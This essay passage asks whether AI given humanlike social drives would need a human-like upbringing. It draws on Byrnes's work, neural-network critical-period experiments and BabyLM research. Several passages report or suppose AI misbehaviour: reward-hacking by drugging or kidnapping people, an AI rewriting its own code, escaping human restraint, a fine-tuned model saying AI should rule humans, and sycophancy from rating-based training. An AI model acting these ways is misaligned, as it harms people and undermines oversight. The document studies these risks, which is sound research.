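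Current language models are not built this way. They learn mostly by predicting text, and developers then train them further with rewards they choose. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) describes the approach behind them as statistical rather than biological. An essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine *Asterisk* notes that the theory is far from validated. Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence and expects researchers to arrive at a more brain-like design. If he is wrong, his theory of the brain has much less to offer AI safety.

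### The worry in four steps

The doubt about the proposal can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Humanlike drives are incomplete instructions. They reward some things and punish others, and leave the rest to learning.
2. In people, this learning relies on expected input, such as responsive caregivers.
3. An AI with humanlike drives would lack much of that input.
4. Its values may therefore not come out human.

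The first premise is very likely true. In a conversation published in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compared children's moral development with the training of AI. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, roughly estimated how little the genes can specify. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If 90 per cent of it does nothing and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, that leaves 7.5 megabytes for about 100 trillion synapses. Even if each synapse stored only one bit, the adult brain would hold more than a million times as much information as those instructions. Yudkowsky guessed both fractions, but even the whole genome would be too small by a factor of more than 10,000.

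Byrnes proposes that certain circuits learn to predict when the innate system is about to react, and in doing so connect its reactions to concepts the person has learned. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, even though the brainstem has no concept of "scientist" or "admiration". The circuits that Byrnes describes can only learn from situations the person has been in.

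But incomplete instructions can still reliably lead to the same result, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise. The evidence for that premise is strong for attachment and mixed for concern about others. Yudkowsky's impression, which he says does not come from formal experiments, is that children in fairly bad circumstances can still develop sympathy. Byrnes argues, much as Scarr did, that twin and adoption studies show ordinary differences in parenting have little effect on personality. This is compatible with the premise, because such studies cannot detect the effect of something that every family provides. They do suggest that if an AI needed care at all, it would need a basic minimum rather than an exceptionally loving home.

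The third premise is true by default, but programmers could arrange an upbringing for the AI or design it not to need one. An infant has to learn to recognise faces and feelings, but programmers could install software that already detects faces and speech. They might also search the AI's internal workings for its concept of human happiness and connect the reward to it directly, an approach Byrnes tentatively favours. These shortcuts can only replace inputs that somebody has identified, and human development may rely on some that are as hard to guess as the mallard embryo's own voice.

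The argument supports the modest conclusion that the AI's values may not be human. Values can differ from ours without being bad, and Byrnes, for example, wants to leave spite out of the AI's drives. But the argument does undermine the easy case for safety, because we can't rely on our experience of people to predict an AI that developed differently.

### A child, a wolf and a rock

Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees as family members, sometimes with terrible injuries, and that a rock raised in a loving family will not acquire human values. The table combines his examples with the deprived children studied in Bucharest.

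| | Raised in a caring family | Not raised in a caring family |
|---|---|---|
| **Human drives** | A child, who usually comes to care about other people | A child in a poorly staffed institution, who often forms no clear attachment to anyone |
| **No human drives** | A wolf, which may accept its carers but remains nervous of strangers; a rock, which does nothing | A wolf in the wild; a rock in a field |

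An AI that had humanlike drives but no upbringing would belong in the top right, with the deprived child. That comparison may be too optimistic, because the children in Bucharest had bodies, companions and some adult attention, and heard people speak. An AI that learned alone could be missing far more.

An AI whose designers copied human drives imperfectly is more like the wolf than the rock. The wolf has social drives, but they differ from a dog's. The hand-reared cubs seldom looked at people's faces, and an AI with slightly wrong drives might likewise pay attention to the wrong parts of a good upbringing.

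### A lever without its machine

In 2008 Yudkowsky criticised the simpler plan of leaving out the drives and raising an AI with kind but firm parents. He compared it to an old television show in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pulls out the lever that makes it do this, and fits the lever to his own ship. His ship can then pass through asteroids too, but a real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks kind parents are like the lever. We notice them because some children have them and others don't, but we overlook the machinery in children that responds to them because every normal child has it.

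He made the same point to Alexander with animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but such an animal needs more built-in machinery than one that always grows thick fur, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to its fur. By the same reasoning, an AI that became kind only if people raised it kindly would be harder to design than one that was kind however it was raised, so anyone who couldn't build the simpler AI couldn't build the one that depended on its upbringing.

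This is a convincing argument against relying on upbringing alone. Alexander noted that a child whose parents punish it for stealing could learn "don't steal" or merely "don't get caught stealing". The punishment fits both lessons, so something in the child must favour one. Alexander wondered whether ordinary learning could explain this, since a five-year-old may be so bad at hiding its thefts that it settles on "never steal" and doesn't reconsider later. Yudkowsky replied that humans have specialised machinery for such matters. His evidence was that people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it involves catching cheats, and that the Soviet Union failed to turn children into selfless citizens. Neither point is decisive, because adults may have learned to catch cheats, and Soviet children also learned from their families and friends, who may have taught something quite different from the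 official lessons.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that empathy needs no specially evolved mechanism because it arises when a brain learns to predict rewards. In his view, seeing someone else in pain resembles being in pain oneself, so the learned reaction carries over. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as people do about tofu and feta. If Byrnes is right, a learner without a drive to care about others would soon stop reacting to their pain as if it were its own.

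The lever argument has less force against a plan that installs the drives first, because the machinery would then exist. The danger is instead that the AI's environment never activates it. An animal that can grow a thick coat in the cold will not grow one if it is always warm. Some kinds of dependence on the environment also require no extra machinery. Humans, for example, need vitamin C from food because their ancestors lost the ability to make it. If human kindness depends on care in a similar way, designers might be able to add what evolution left out, provided they could work out what it was.

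Alexander also asked why engineers couldn't observe how evolution built morality into people and copy the design. Yudkowsky answered that this can't work with anything like current methods. Training a huge network by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections that each reduce its errors, will not yield a brain with a few megabytes of wiring instructions and a childhood. Current AI uses a single learning process to do what evolution and childhood do separately in humans. Byrnes's proposal avoids this particular objection because it assumes a different kind of AI, with a separate reward function that programmers can write.

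### What decides who counts as a person

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers what might go wrong if somebody copied two human drives, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward, into a powerful AI. Sympathy reward makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when the friend seems to be suffering. Approval reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about that person, and it makes people want others to like and admire them. Byrnes thinks an AI would need both. With sympathy reward alone, it might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because this would produce a great deal of pleasure. Approval reward pushes against this by leading people to take pride in following norms and respecting what others want.

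Neither drive can work unless the brain registers that it is thinking about a person. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes suggests that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem does this, and that learning lets it respond to people who are out of sight. He thinks the circuit starts with innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. If an AI's version of the circuit failed to respond to people, the AI might care about them as little as most people care about bacteria. If it responded too readily, the AI might divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears.

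Experience may affect even these basic detectors, as it seems to have done in the monkeys raised without seeing faces. Those monkeys could still see bodies, and hear and smell other monkeys. An AI that learned only from text would have none of these cues, so its programmers would need some other way to mark which of its concepts refer to people. Byrnes suggests giving it conventional software for detecting faces and voices, tuned to people rather than animals. He expects the AI would still treat animals well to the extent that people want it to.

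Good detectors would not be enough, because people also change their minds about who deserves sympathy. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay or befriending people who love bees. Sympathy can also lead people to care about fewer others. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to witness, the easiest relief may be to look away. People can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or really doing fine. An intelligent AI with sympathy reward would have the same incentive to avoid this discomfort.

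Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his explanation is approval reward, since people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. But this only helps among people who admire compassion. Byrnes gives the example of a man who takes pride in becoming a wine expert because his friends all love wine. With different friends, the same drive could have made him proud of something else. A reader of Byrnes's *Social drives 2* objected that approval can keep a norm going but cannot start one. Byrnes proposed in reply that social patterns first arise for other reasons. So approval reward depends on people who already have norms, and it matters a great deal which people an AI learns from.

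The circuit is hypothetical, but the problem does not depend on its details, because any drive to care about people needs some way to identify them.

### Raising an AI like a child

David Jilk, Seth Herd and two colleagues argued in 2017 that it makes sense to reason about an AI as though it were human if it imitates the essential computations of the human mind. They thought drives that promote social interaction might be essential to such an AI's abilities and might also help make it friendly. They proposed raising the AI in a loving family, but only after installing humanlike social drives, so Yudkowsky's lever argument does not apply to their proposal.

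Jilk (2022) still held this view in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*. He wants an AI that resembles a human mind throughout and is "educated and reared much like a human child". People know a lot about how children develop morally and almost nothing about how an alien kind of mind would, so he prefers the more familiar risk. He accepts that we could not predict the AI's goals, just as parents can't predict what their children will want as adults. At most, he hopes the AI would want to preserve humanity as the source of its culture.

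Byrnes replied that the next step is to understand human social instincts well enough to write them as computer code, which nobody can do yet. Another reader pointed out that an AI's mind could be very close to a human's and still resemble that of a person with severe delusions. A laboratory can dismiss a colleague like that, and a group of people can stop one of its members from seizing power, but it may be much harder to restrain an AI that thinks far faster than its makers.

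Herd no longer considers the 2017 approach adequate, for two reasons. First, human social instincts are so hard to reconstruct that an AI probably won't have them. Second, people behave well only in the right kind of society. Ordinary people with normal sympathies have taken part in slavery and genocide, partly because they believed convenient falsehoods and partly because they feared what would happen to their families if they refused.

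Herd's second reason would apply even to an AI with perfectly humanlike drives and an excellent childhood. People restrain each other throughout their lives, and an AI much more powerful than anyone around it would escape most of that restraint. Byrnes takes the problem seriously, because much of approval reward's effect on human behaviour may depend on the risk of getting caught, and a very capable AI might run no such risk. He thinks some people are honest mainly because they take pride in it, and that this motive could survive a large imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

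### Does training matter more than design?

Viteri (2023), in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and training procedure matter more than the hardware, the architecture or the learning algorithm. Few kinds of mind work well, so capable networks tend to arrive at the same concepts. For example, image classifiers tend to develop curve detectors. Values are built from concepts, and Viteri thinks the need to cooperate on a large scale pushes them in a human direction. If octopuses had developed an economy that could manufacture computers, Viteri would expect them to have reasonably human values. Viteri warns, however, that an AI could become powerful long before it became wise, and concludes that alignment researchers should try to be good parents.

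Byrnes disagreed in a long exchange beneath the essay. He described a program that wanders around a family's home until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years. Living in a child's surroundings does not give this program a child's upbringing. Viteri replied that the essay was not really about this kind of AI, but specifying the kind of AI already specifies much of its nature. Byrnes's other example was an AI that learns purely by predicting what comes next. It would say "I'm hungry" in situations where people usually say so, and it would learn to ignore a hunger signal of its own because the signal would not improve its predictions.

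Byrnes also cited Nicaraguan Sign Language. Children there developed a grammar that nobody had shown them, and he doubted that networks with random starting connections and no human language in their data could do the same. Viteri thought they might, if they first learned to solve other hard problems and then had to communicate. The Nicaraguan case is less one-sided than Byrnes suggests, because the grammar developed only once deaf children came together. It is better evidence for his formula, in which both terms matter, than for built-in abilities alone.

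Byrnes's strongest example was an exact copy of a high-functioning sociopath's brain, raised by a loving family in a humanlike body. Viteri agreed that it would grow up to be a sociopath, and changed the claim to say that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence. Byrnes replied that people can be both highly competent and cruel, citing William Shockley, a brilliant physicist and notorious racist. Until Viteri says where the level lies, the new claim is very hard to test. The two disagree less about language models than they seem to, since Byrnes agrees that these models sound human because they learned from human writing.

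### Outgrowing a childhood

Programmers can choose the setting in which a brain-like AGI starts to learn, but it would keep learning after it left. Byrnes compares this to a child whose parents shape its behaviour at home, but who later moves to a distant city and adopts habits that work better there. In his theory, a desire lasts only while it predicts reward. An AI that learned to value honesty among kind companions could stop valuing it if honesty later brought no reward. As a first approximation, Byrnes therefore advises people to ignore the AI's childhood. In the long run, its motives would depend on its reward function and on the real world, which nobody controls.

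*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that long learning can also fit an AI's motives too closely to the reward function, including the function's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, for instance, the AI might kidnap people's families to make them give good feedback.

Byrnes then qualifies this advice by noting that people who grow up in very different cultures or religions end up with different ideas of a good life. He mentions feral children and Romanian orphans as more extreme cases. An AI with unlimited time would perhaps get over its childhood, but it might first take irreversible actions or rewrite its own code in a way that made its early desires permanent. Its childhood could also be much stranger than any human's. Byrnes thinks a loving human family would probably provide suitable experience for an AI with the right drives, but he doubts that this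 is necessary or practical.

Whether an AI could outgrow its childhood also depends on whether it has sensitive periods. Deaf adults who learned a first language late show that people cannot outgrow everything. An AI that learned equally easily at every age would lose the benefits of a good upbringing more readily than a person does, but it could also recover more fully from a bad one, or from having had none. Programmers could instead make the AI harder to change once its early training had gone well, but its mistakes would also be harder to correct.

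## Whether training data and interactive environments could supply the missing input

If an AI had no sensitive periods, its makers could supply a missing input late without losing anything by the delay. An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. It has no inhibitory neurons that mature on a schedule and no perineuronal nets, which gives some reason to expect that it has no sensitive periods. Yet some networks show something like a critical period, so the order in which an AI receives its training data may matter.

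### Blurred images at the start of training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to sort photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories, such as cats and lorries. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroys the fine detail. They trained each network on only blurred images for a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the training images, and then on clear images for another 160 epochs.

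If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than one trained only on clear images, with up to three times as many errors. To find the most sensitive stage, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs starting at different points. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and later blur did little or nothing. Kittens that have one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages show a similarly shaped curve.

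The kind of deficit also mattered. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the category labels caused no lasting harm, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues compare the noise result with kittens reared in the dark, which stay sensitive for longer. Noise contains no information about real images, whereas blurred images lead the network to a solution that doesn't use fine detail.

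Achille and colleagues base their explanation on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's answers depend on its weights. A small shift δw in the weights changes the output probabilities by an amount roughly proportional to δw·F·δw, where F is the Fisher information matrix. A weight with low Fisher information could change or disappear with little effect. In ordinary training, the total Fisher information rose steeply in the early epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with the total. They liken the rise and fall in Fisher information to the surplus and pruning of synapses in the visual cortex of macaques.

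Networks first trained on blurred images relied mainly on their upper layers, which handle the overall look of a picture. The balance shifted back towards the middle layers if clear images arrived early, but the middle layers stayed underdeveloped if clear images arrived late. This plausibly explains what goes wrong, although the match between the two curves does not prove that falling Fisher information causes the loss.

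### Competition in very simple networks

Blurring a network's entire input resembles cataracts in both eyes more than the closing of one. To model something closer to the closing of one eye, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, gave each half of an image its own pathway through the early layers and blurred the input to one pathway at the start of training. After 180 further epochs of normal images, the units near the output still responded only to the pathway that had been clear, much like the cortical cells of a kitten after one eye has been closed. Networks also trained to reconstruct each input from the other were far more resistant to this damage.

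Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, then looked for the simplest system that behaves this way. In a linear network each layer only multiplies and adds, so the researchers could write equations for its learning. Two pathways of D layers each add their outputs together. A pathway's strength, K, is the product of the weights along it. If a pathway's layers start out balanced, K grows at a rate proportional to

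K^(2 − 2/D) × (target − combined strength of both pathways).

With one layer, the exponent is zero, so both pathways grow equally fast regardless of their strength. With more layers, the stronger pathway grows faster. In an invented example, the target is 1, and an experimenter blocks pathway B, leaving it at 0.01, until pathway A reaches 0.1. Solving the equation gives these final strengths.

| Layers in each pathway | Open pathway (A) | Blocked pathway (B) |
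|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Blocking B after both pathways have finished growing changes nothing, because nothing is left to learn and the second factor is therefore zero. Kleinman and colleagues also repeated Guillery's experiment on competition between the eyes by permanently removing one feature from the open pathway. The blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

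*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes this result as winner-take-all dynamics that follow from a manufactured defect. That seems fair, and it limits what the result shows, because the linear network still produces the right output and only how much each pathway contributes changes. To find lasting errors, Kleinman and colleagues used a task like predicting film ratings, in which a network fills in a 100 by 100 grid of numbers when given only some of them. Training first on a more complicated grid made the network worse at a simpler one, and networks with more layers suffered more. But the effect appeared when the network was given 2,000 of the numbers and vanished when it was given 3,000. Enough good data later can therefore make up for poor early training, at least in a system this simple.

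### Where the likeness to eye closure stops

In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the blur result, then almost closed the gap in accuracy by resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the clear images arrived. The learning rate is the size of the adjustments a network makes at each step, and engineers usually shrink it as training goes on. Achille and colleagues had found a critical period even with a constant rate, but the learning rate may still be responsible. Their constant rate was a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, which may have been too small for the network to escape its early solution.

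Engineers can raise a network's learning rate at any time. The nearest equivalents in animals, such as keeping them in darkness, have worked only in some species or at some ages. A kitten's critical period also depends partly on processes other than learning, whereas these networks mature only through training.

In the least reassuring experiment, Pawlak corrupted the images in only some of the categories. Networks later tended to misplace clear images into those categories, though overall accuracy stayed high. Resetting the learning rate also helped less. By analogy, a gap in one part of an AI's early experience could be hard to detect from its average performance.

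Research on language suggests that the timing of input matters most for the lowest levels of a skill. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on one language and then another. People who start a second language late usually learn it less well but keep their first. The models learned the second language as well or better when it came later, but they forgot the first. When the researchers penalized changes to the weights that mattered most to the first language, the models showed both human patterns. The researchers did not simulate a late first language, the case that does the most harm to deaf children, because a model would have to spend its early training on something other than language.

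Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, simulated the experience of children adopted abroad, who forget their birth language but relearn its sounds unusually fast. They trained speech recognisers on one language, such as German, then switched them abruptly to another, such as French. Accuracy on German soon fell to 25.9 per cent, about what the system scored when given the wrong audio, while accuracy on French matched that of a system trained only on French. Yet the lowest four of the twelve layers kept traces of the first language. The models relearned it 14 per cent faster than models with no earlier training on it, and replacing their lowest layers with those of a model without that training removed much of the advantage. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because the layers above depend on them.

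If the same holds for social abilities, early input would matter most for basic ones, such as an AI's ability to recognize that it is dealing with a person. Opinions and manners, which fewer other abilities build on, would stay easier to revise. This extrapolates from experiments on sounds and pictures, none of which tested social abilities. Very long training can also reduce a network's general ability to learn, as *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) notes, so supplying an input late carries some risk even without a critical period.

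### One child's view of the world

Researchers have also asked how much a network can learn from only the input a child receives. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a camera that a boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. The researchers trained a network on 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances to give similar internal codes to frames and utterances that occurred together and different codes to those that did not.

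The researchers tested the network as psychologists test toddlers, by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from. Guessing would score 25 per cent. On 22 common words, with frames from the boy's own recordings, the network scored 61.6 per cent. CLIP, a much larger model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so they no longer matched the frames, the network's score fell to 26.7 per cent. It scored only 34.7 per cent on photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background. Some of its mistakes came from the boy's experience. For example, it confused "hand" with "sand" because his family mostly mentioned hands while he was playing with sand.

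Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, extended the work to all three children in the same collection, using about 500 hours of automatically transcribed video. They trained separate networks for each child and tested them on 41 words, using new frames from that child's videos. The best networks scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. On objects against a white background they scored from about 28 to 37 per cent, so some barely beat guessing. The 43 per cent score was for the girl whose parents often talked about things she could not see. Vong and Lake think the scores differed because the children had different numbers of moments when what the child heard closely matched what the child saw. Three children are too few to establish this, and the boy with the best score had nearly three times as many such moments as the boy who scored two points lower.

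These networks learned the names of visible things. The tests did not cover verbs in use, intentions or beliefs, and a network trained on separate still frames has little chance of learning what an action is. Some of the networks' input also came from interaction. The boy chose where to look, held things up and made noises, and his parents responded by naming what interested him. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the network benefited from his actions and attention. Nobody responded to the network itself, but part of its training data came from people responding to a child.

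### Child-sized collections of text

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. Its two main tracks limit the text to 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Commercial models learn from trillions of words. Vong and colleagues cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. By that estimate, 10 million words equal about one and a half to five years of input, and 100 million words equal about 14 to 50 years, far more than any child needs to speak fluently.

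Models trained on these collections learn a good deal of grammar. They learn less about sentences such as "What did the boy buy?", where the question word stands for something missing later in the sentence. Four models from the challenge learned part of this pattern but often failed to extend it to related sentences. After the first round, the organisers concluded that models can gain robust grammatical knowledge from about as many words as a person encounters while growing up, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's.

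*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared speech to children with equal amounts of Wikipedia text in English, French and German and found no reliable advantage for the speech. Images don't obviously help either. One entry described in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirmed earlier reports that models trained on images and text do worse on purely linguistic tests. Both inputs may still help children. Speech to children, for example, comes with gaze, timing and shared attention, which transcripts leave out.

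*BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) also announced a track of the BabyLM challenge in which a small model learns from a teacher that adapts its material to the pupil. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that interaction with a larger model can produce strong small models. Suchir Salhan and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model trained on 100 million words to give replies that fit the conversation, as a caregiver's replies fit a child's. Its replies became more grammatical and coherent, but adapting the teacher's wording to the pupil added little. In the 2026 round, interaction no longer has a separate track, but entrants may use it within the main ones (BabyLM, 2026).

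These experiments show that a teacher can help a model learn language from little data. They provide no evidence about attachment or concern for others, because the teacher's only job is to improve the model's sentences, and the model has no drives that a teacher could satisfy.

### Five inputs and four ways to supply them

Text certainly supplies a language in use, which is the best established of the near-universal inputs. The table covers three others, which field studies support to different degrees, as well as other children and the everyday behavior that every child can watch.

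| Input | Text | Video | Conversation with users | Simulated societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive partner | Descriptions of people responding | People responding to each other, never to the learner | Prompt replies, mostly from strangers with a task in mind | Prompt replies at any speed, if the simulated partner is good enough |
| Stable caregivers | Accounts of family life | One family over years, if someone records it | Rarely, because users come and go | Easy to arrange, but the caregivers are programs |
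| Peers | Stories about children | Children at play | Almost none, because users are not fellow learners | Other agents at the same stage |
| Enforced norms | Rules, reasons and arguments, with no consequences for the learner | Other people being corrected | Complaints and ratings, which may reward flattery | Real penalties, under rules that designers choose or agents develop |
| Observed conduct | An enormous supply, weighted towards what people find worth writing about | A large supply, including tone and expression | What users reveal about themselves | Only what the simulated people can do |

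Conversation with users looks like the closest match to a responsive partner, but in today's language models it comes very late. A model first learns from a large amount of text, and its weights are mostly set before anyone talks to it. It also usually learns nothing during a conversation. Developers may later collect ratings from users and train on them, so the feedback reaches the model slowly and indirectly.

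Training on ratings also rewards models for saying what people like to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Children look for approval too, but their caregivers usually know them well and often disapprove.

Simulated societies can supply real enforcement, which text cannot. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to gather berries in a simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm was delayed, so individual agents had trouble learning to avoid it. The group had a taboo against eating it, and agents could punish each other for violations. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, helped the agents learn to enforce and obey the useful one, apparently because it gave them more practice. The experiment illustrates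 norms as an input, though the designers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders.

Norms can also arise without a designer choosing them. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) put language models in groups, paired them at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name. The groups settled on shared names with nobody in charge, and a small committed minority could overturn those names. The models had already learned from human text how people coordinate, so the result does not show that agents without that background would do the same. Agreeing on a name is also much easier than agreeing not to exploit a weaker member of the group.

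Stable caregivers are the hardest input to supply from recordings. It seems to matter to a child that particular people keep coming back and respond to that child, which people in a film of another family cannot do. A simulated caregiver could do both, at least in outward behaviour. Whether this would have the same effect depends on how the AI's drives recognise a person, and nobody yet knows how to program that recognition.

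### Could watching do most of the work?

Byrnes, whose proposal to give AI humanlike drives raised the question of upbringing, suspects that children learn more about social life by watching people than by interacting with them. He thinks Westerners overrate deliberate teaching, and cites Lancy's review of how rare it is elsewhere. He considers watching active, because a watcher can choose what to attend to, predict what will happen next and practise afterwards. He doubts that an AI could do without interaction entirely, but interaction might be a small part of a childhood spent mostly watching.

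Byrnes's practical argument is based on speed. Computer chips switch about every half a nanosecond, while neurons work with a precision of perhaps five milliseconds, so a chip is about ten million times faster. Even if engineers are 10,000 times worse than evolution at making many parts work at once, a simulated brain would run 1,000 times faster than a real one, and twenty years of experience would take about a week. Byrnes stresses that the true figure could be much lower or higher.

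Live contact with people cannot be sped up. At the rate recorded for Tseltal children, counting ten hours of each day, speech addressed to a child adds up to roughly 660 hours over three years, or nearly four weeks without a break. Even this much conversation would take longer than the simulated childhood. A laboratory that insisted on thousands of hours of contact would fall behind rivals that did without it, and might have to repeat the process for each failed attempt. Byrnes notes that ten copies of the AI could each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned. He thinks this might be almost as good as ten hours in a row.

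Timing is another difficulty. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's, a partner who replies after one second would seem to take about 17 minutes. Babies look away more when their mother's responses come a second late, so a human partner might not count as responsive at all unless the AI slowed down to human speed. Slowing it down for those hours would lose the time that Byrnes hoped to save.

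Videos avoid the problem, since a computer can play them at any speed. Byrnes imagines also labeling which characters deserve admiration, because people tend to imitate those they admire. A programmer might be able to choose whom an AI admires, while a parent can only hope that a child will admire the right classmates. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether any of this would work.

Evidence from children is mixed on whether learning language requires direct interaction. In Kuhl's study, infants learned Mandarin consonants from a person but not from a video, whereas Tseltal babies apparently learn words from conversations not addressed to them. Networks trained on head-camera recordings have learned some words from video by association alone, so a result about babies and screens need not apply to machines. Watching may well be enough for learning words.

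Training data looks less promising as a source of attachment and concern for others. Children in Bucharest's institutions could watch caregivers and other children all day, but most failed to form clear attachments because they lacked somebody who responded to them in particular. Byrnes could reply that an AI needs only good values, not attachments, and that people acquire many of their values from those they observe. But the Bucharest trial linked caregivers' responses to distress with less callousness in boys, so being responded to may foster concern for others in a way that watching people does not.

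### What text and character training change

Today's language models have learned from written accounts of more behaviour than any child observes, and several recent experiments test how this affects them. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion of AI. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful options more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training reduced these differences but did not remove them, so text about other AI systems can have a lasting effect on a model's own behaviour.

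Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. This did not happen when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, so the difference came from what the examples implied about the assistant's motives. Children may similarly draw different lessons from the same act depending on why they think somebody did it.

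Developers also train models for character directly. In 2024, Anthropic described how it does this for its Claude models. The model writes messages relevant to a desired trait, such as curiosity, then produces several replies and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Further training favours the higher-ranked replies. Sharan Maiya and colleagues (2025) published an open version of the method and tried it with eleven characters. The trained characters held up better against attempts to talk the model out of them than characters set by instructions alone.

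Nobody responds to the model in this process except the people who write the list of traits and check the results. If the process works well enough, it is evidence that decent conduct does not require a simulated childhood, but its relevance to an AI with humanlike drives is limited. A language model learns to continue text as a certain kind of character would, so descriptions of good characters shape its behavior directly. A learner driven by rewards might read the same descriptions as information about people and remain indifferent to them.

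### Language models as parents

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to build a program like a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult mind. Language models have made one version of this easier, because they can take the adult's role. In 2023 Cédric Colas and colleagues put a learning agent in a text-based game and had a language model describe what the agent had just achieved, suggest new goals and judge whether it had reached them. The agent learned a wide range of skills without anyone writing a list of goals. Ziqiao Ma, Zekun Wang and Joyce Chai (2024) had a small language model attempt a piece of text and a larger model then demonstrate a better version. The reward depended on how good the attempt was for the small model's stage of training. Small models learned words faster this way than from text alone.

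A surrogate parent of this kind could keep pace with a fast learner without tiring, which would solve the speed problem, but it would also pass on its own faults. A learner rewarded with a program's approval may find replies that the program rates highly but no sensible person would. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so adding more copies might not expose the problem. Children usually have several caregivers with different judgement, so combining several kinds of model with some human contact would imitate their upbringing more closely.

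In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed raising populations of brain-like agents in closed simulations. They would grow up together in a world without advanced technology, unaware that it was simulated, and researchers would keep the designs that produced the most altruistic adults. This would supply peers, norms and some form of caregivers. But the agents would have to behave as well outside the simulation as inside it, where they had little power over anyone. They would also keep learning, and *Bounded Alignment* warns that such a system's initial good behaviour could fade through dilution or through its own choice.

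If designers raise agents in stages, the order of the stages probably matters. Harlow's isolated monkeys, for example, recovered with partners who offered contact before play. It might be sensible to start an agent with a single responsive caregiver and add peers, rules and strangers later, but this order copies a human sequence, and researchers have never tested its parts separately.

In a simulation, researchers could raise identical agents with and without a responsive partner, supply the partner late to some of them, and compare how the agents treat others as adults. Wiesel and Hubel used a similar design when they closed and reopened kittens' eyes. If the agents could suffer, the experiment would face the same objection as one on children.
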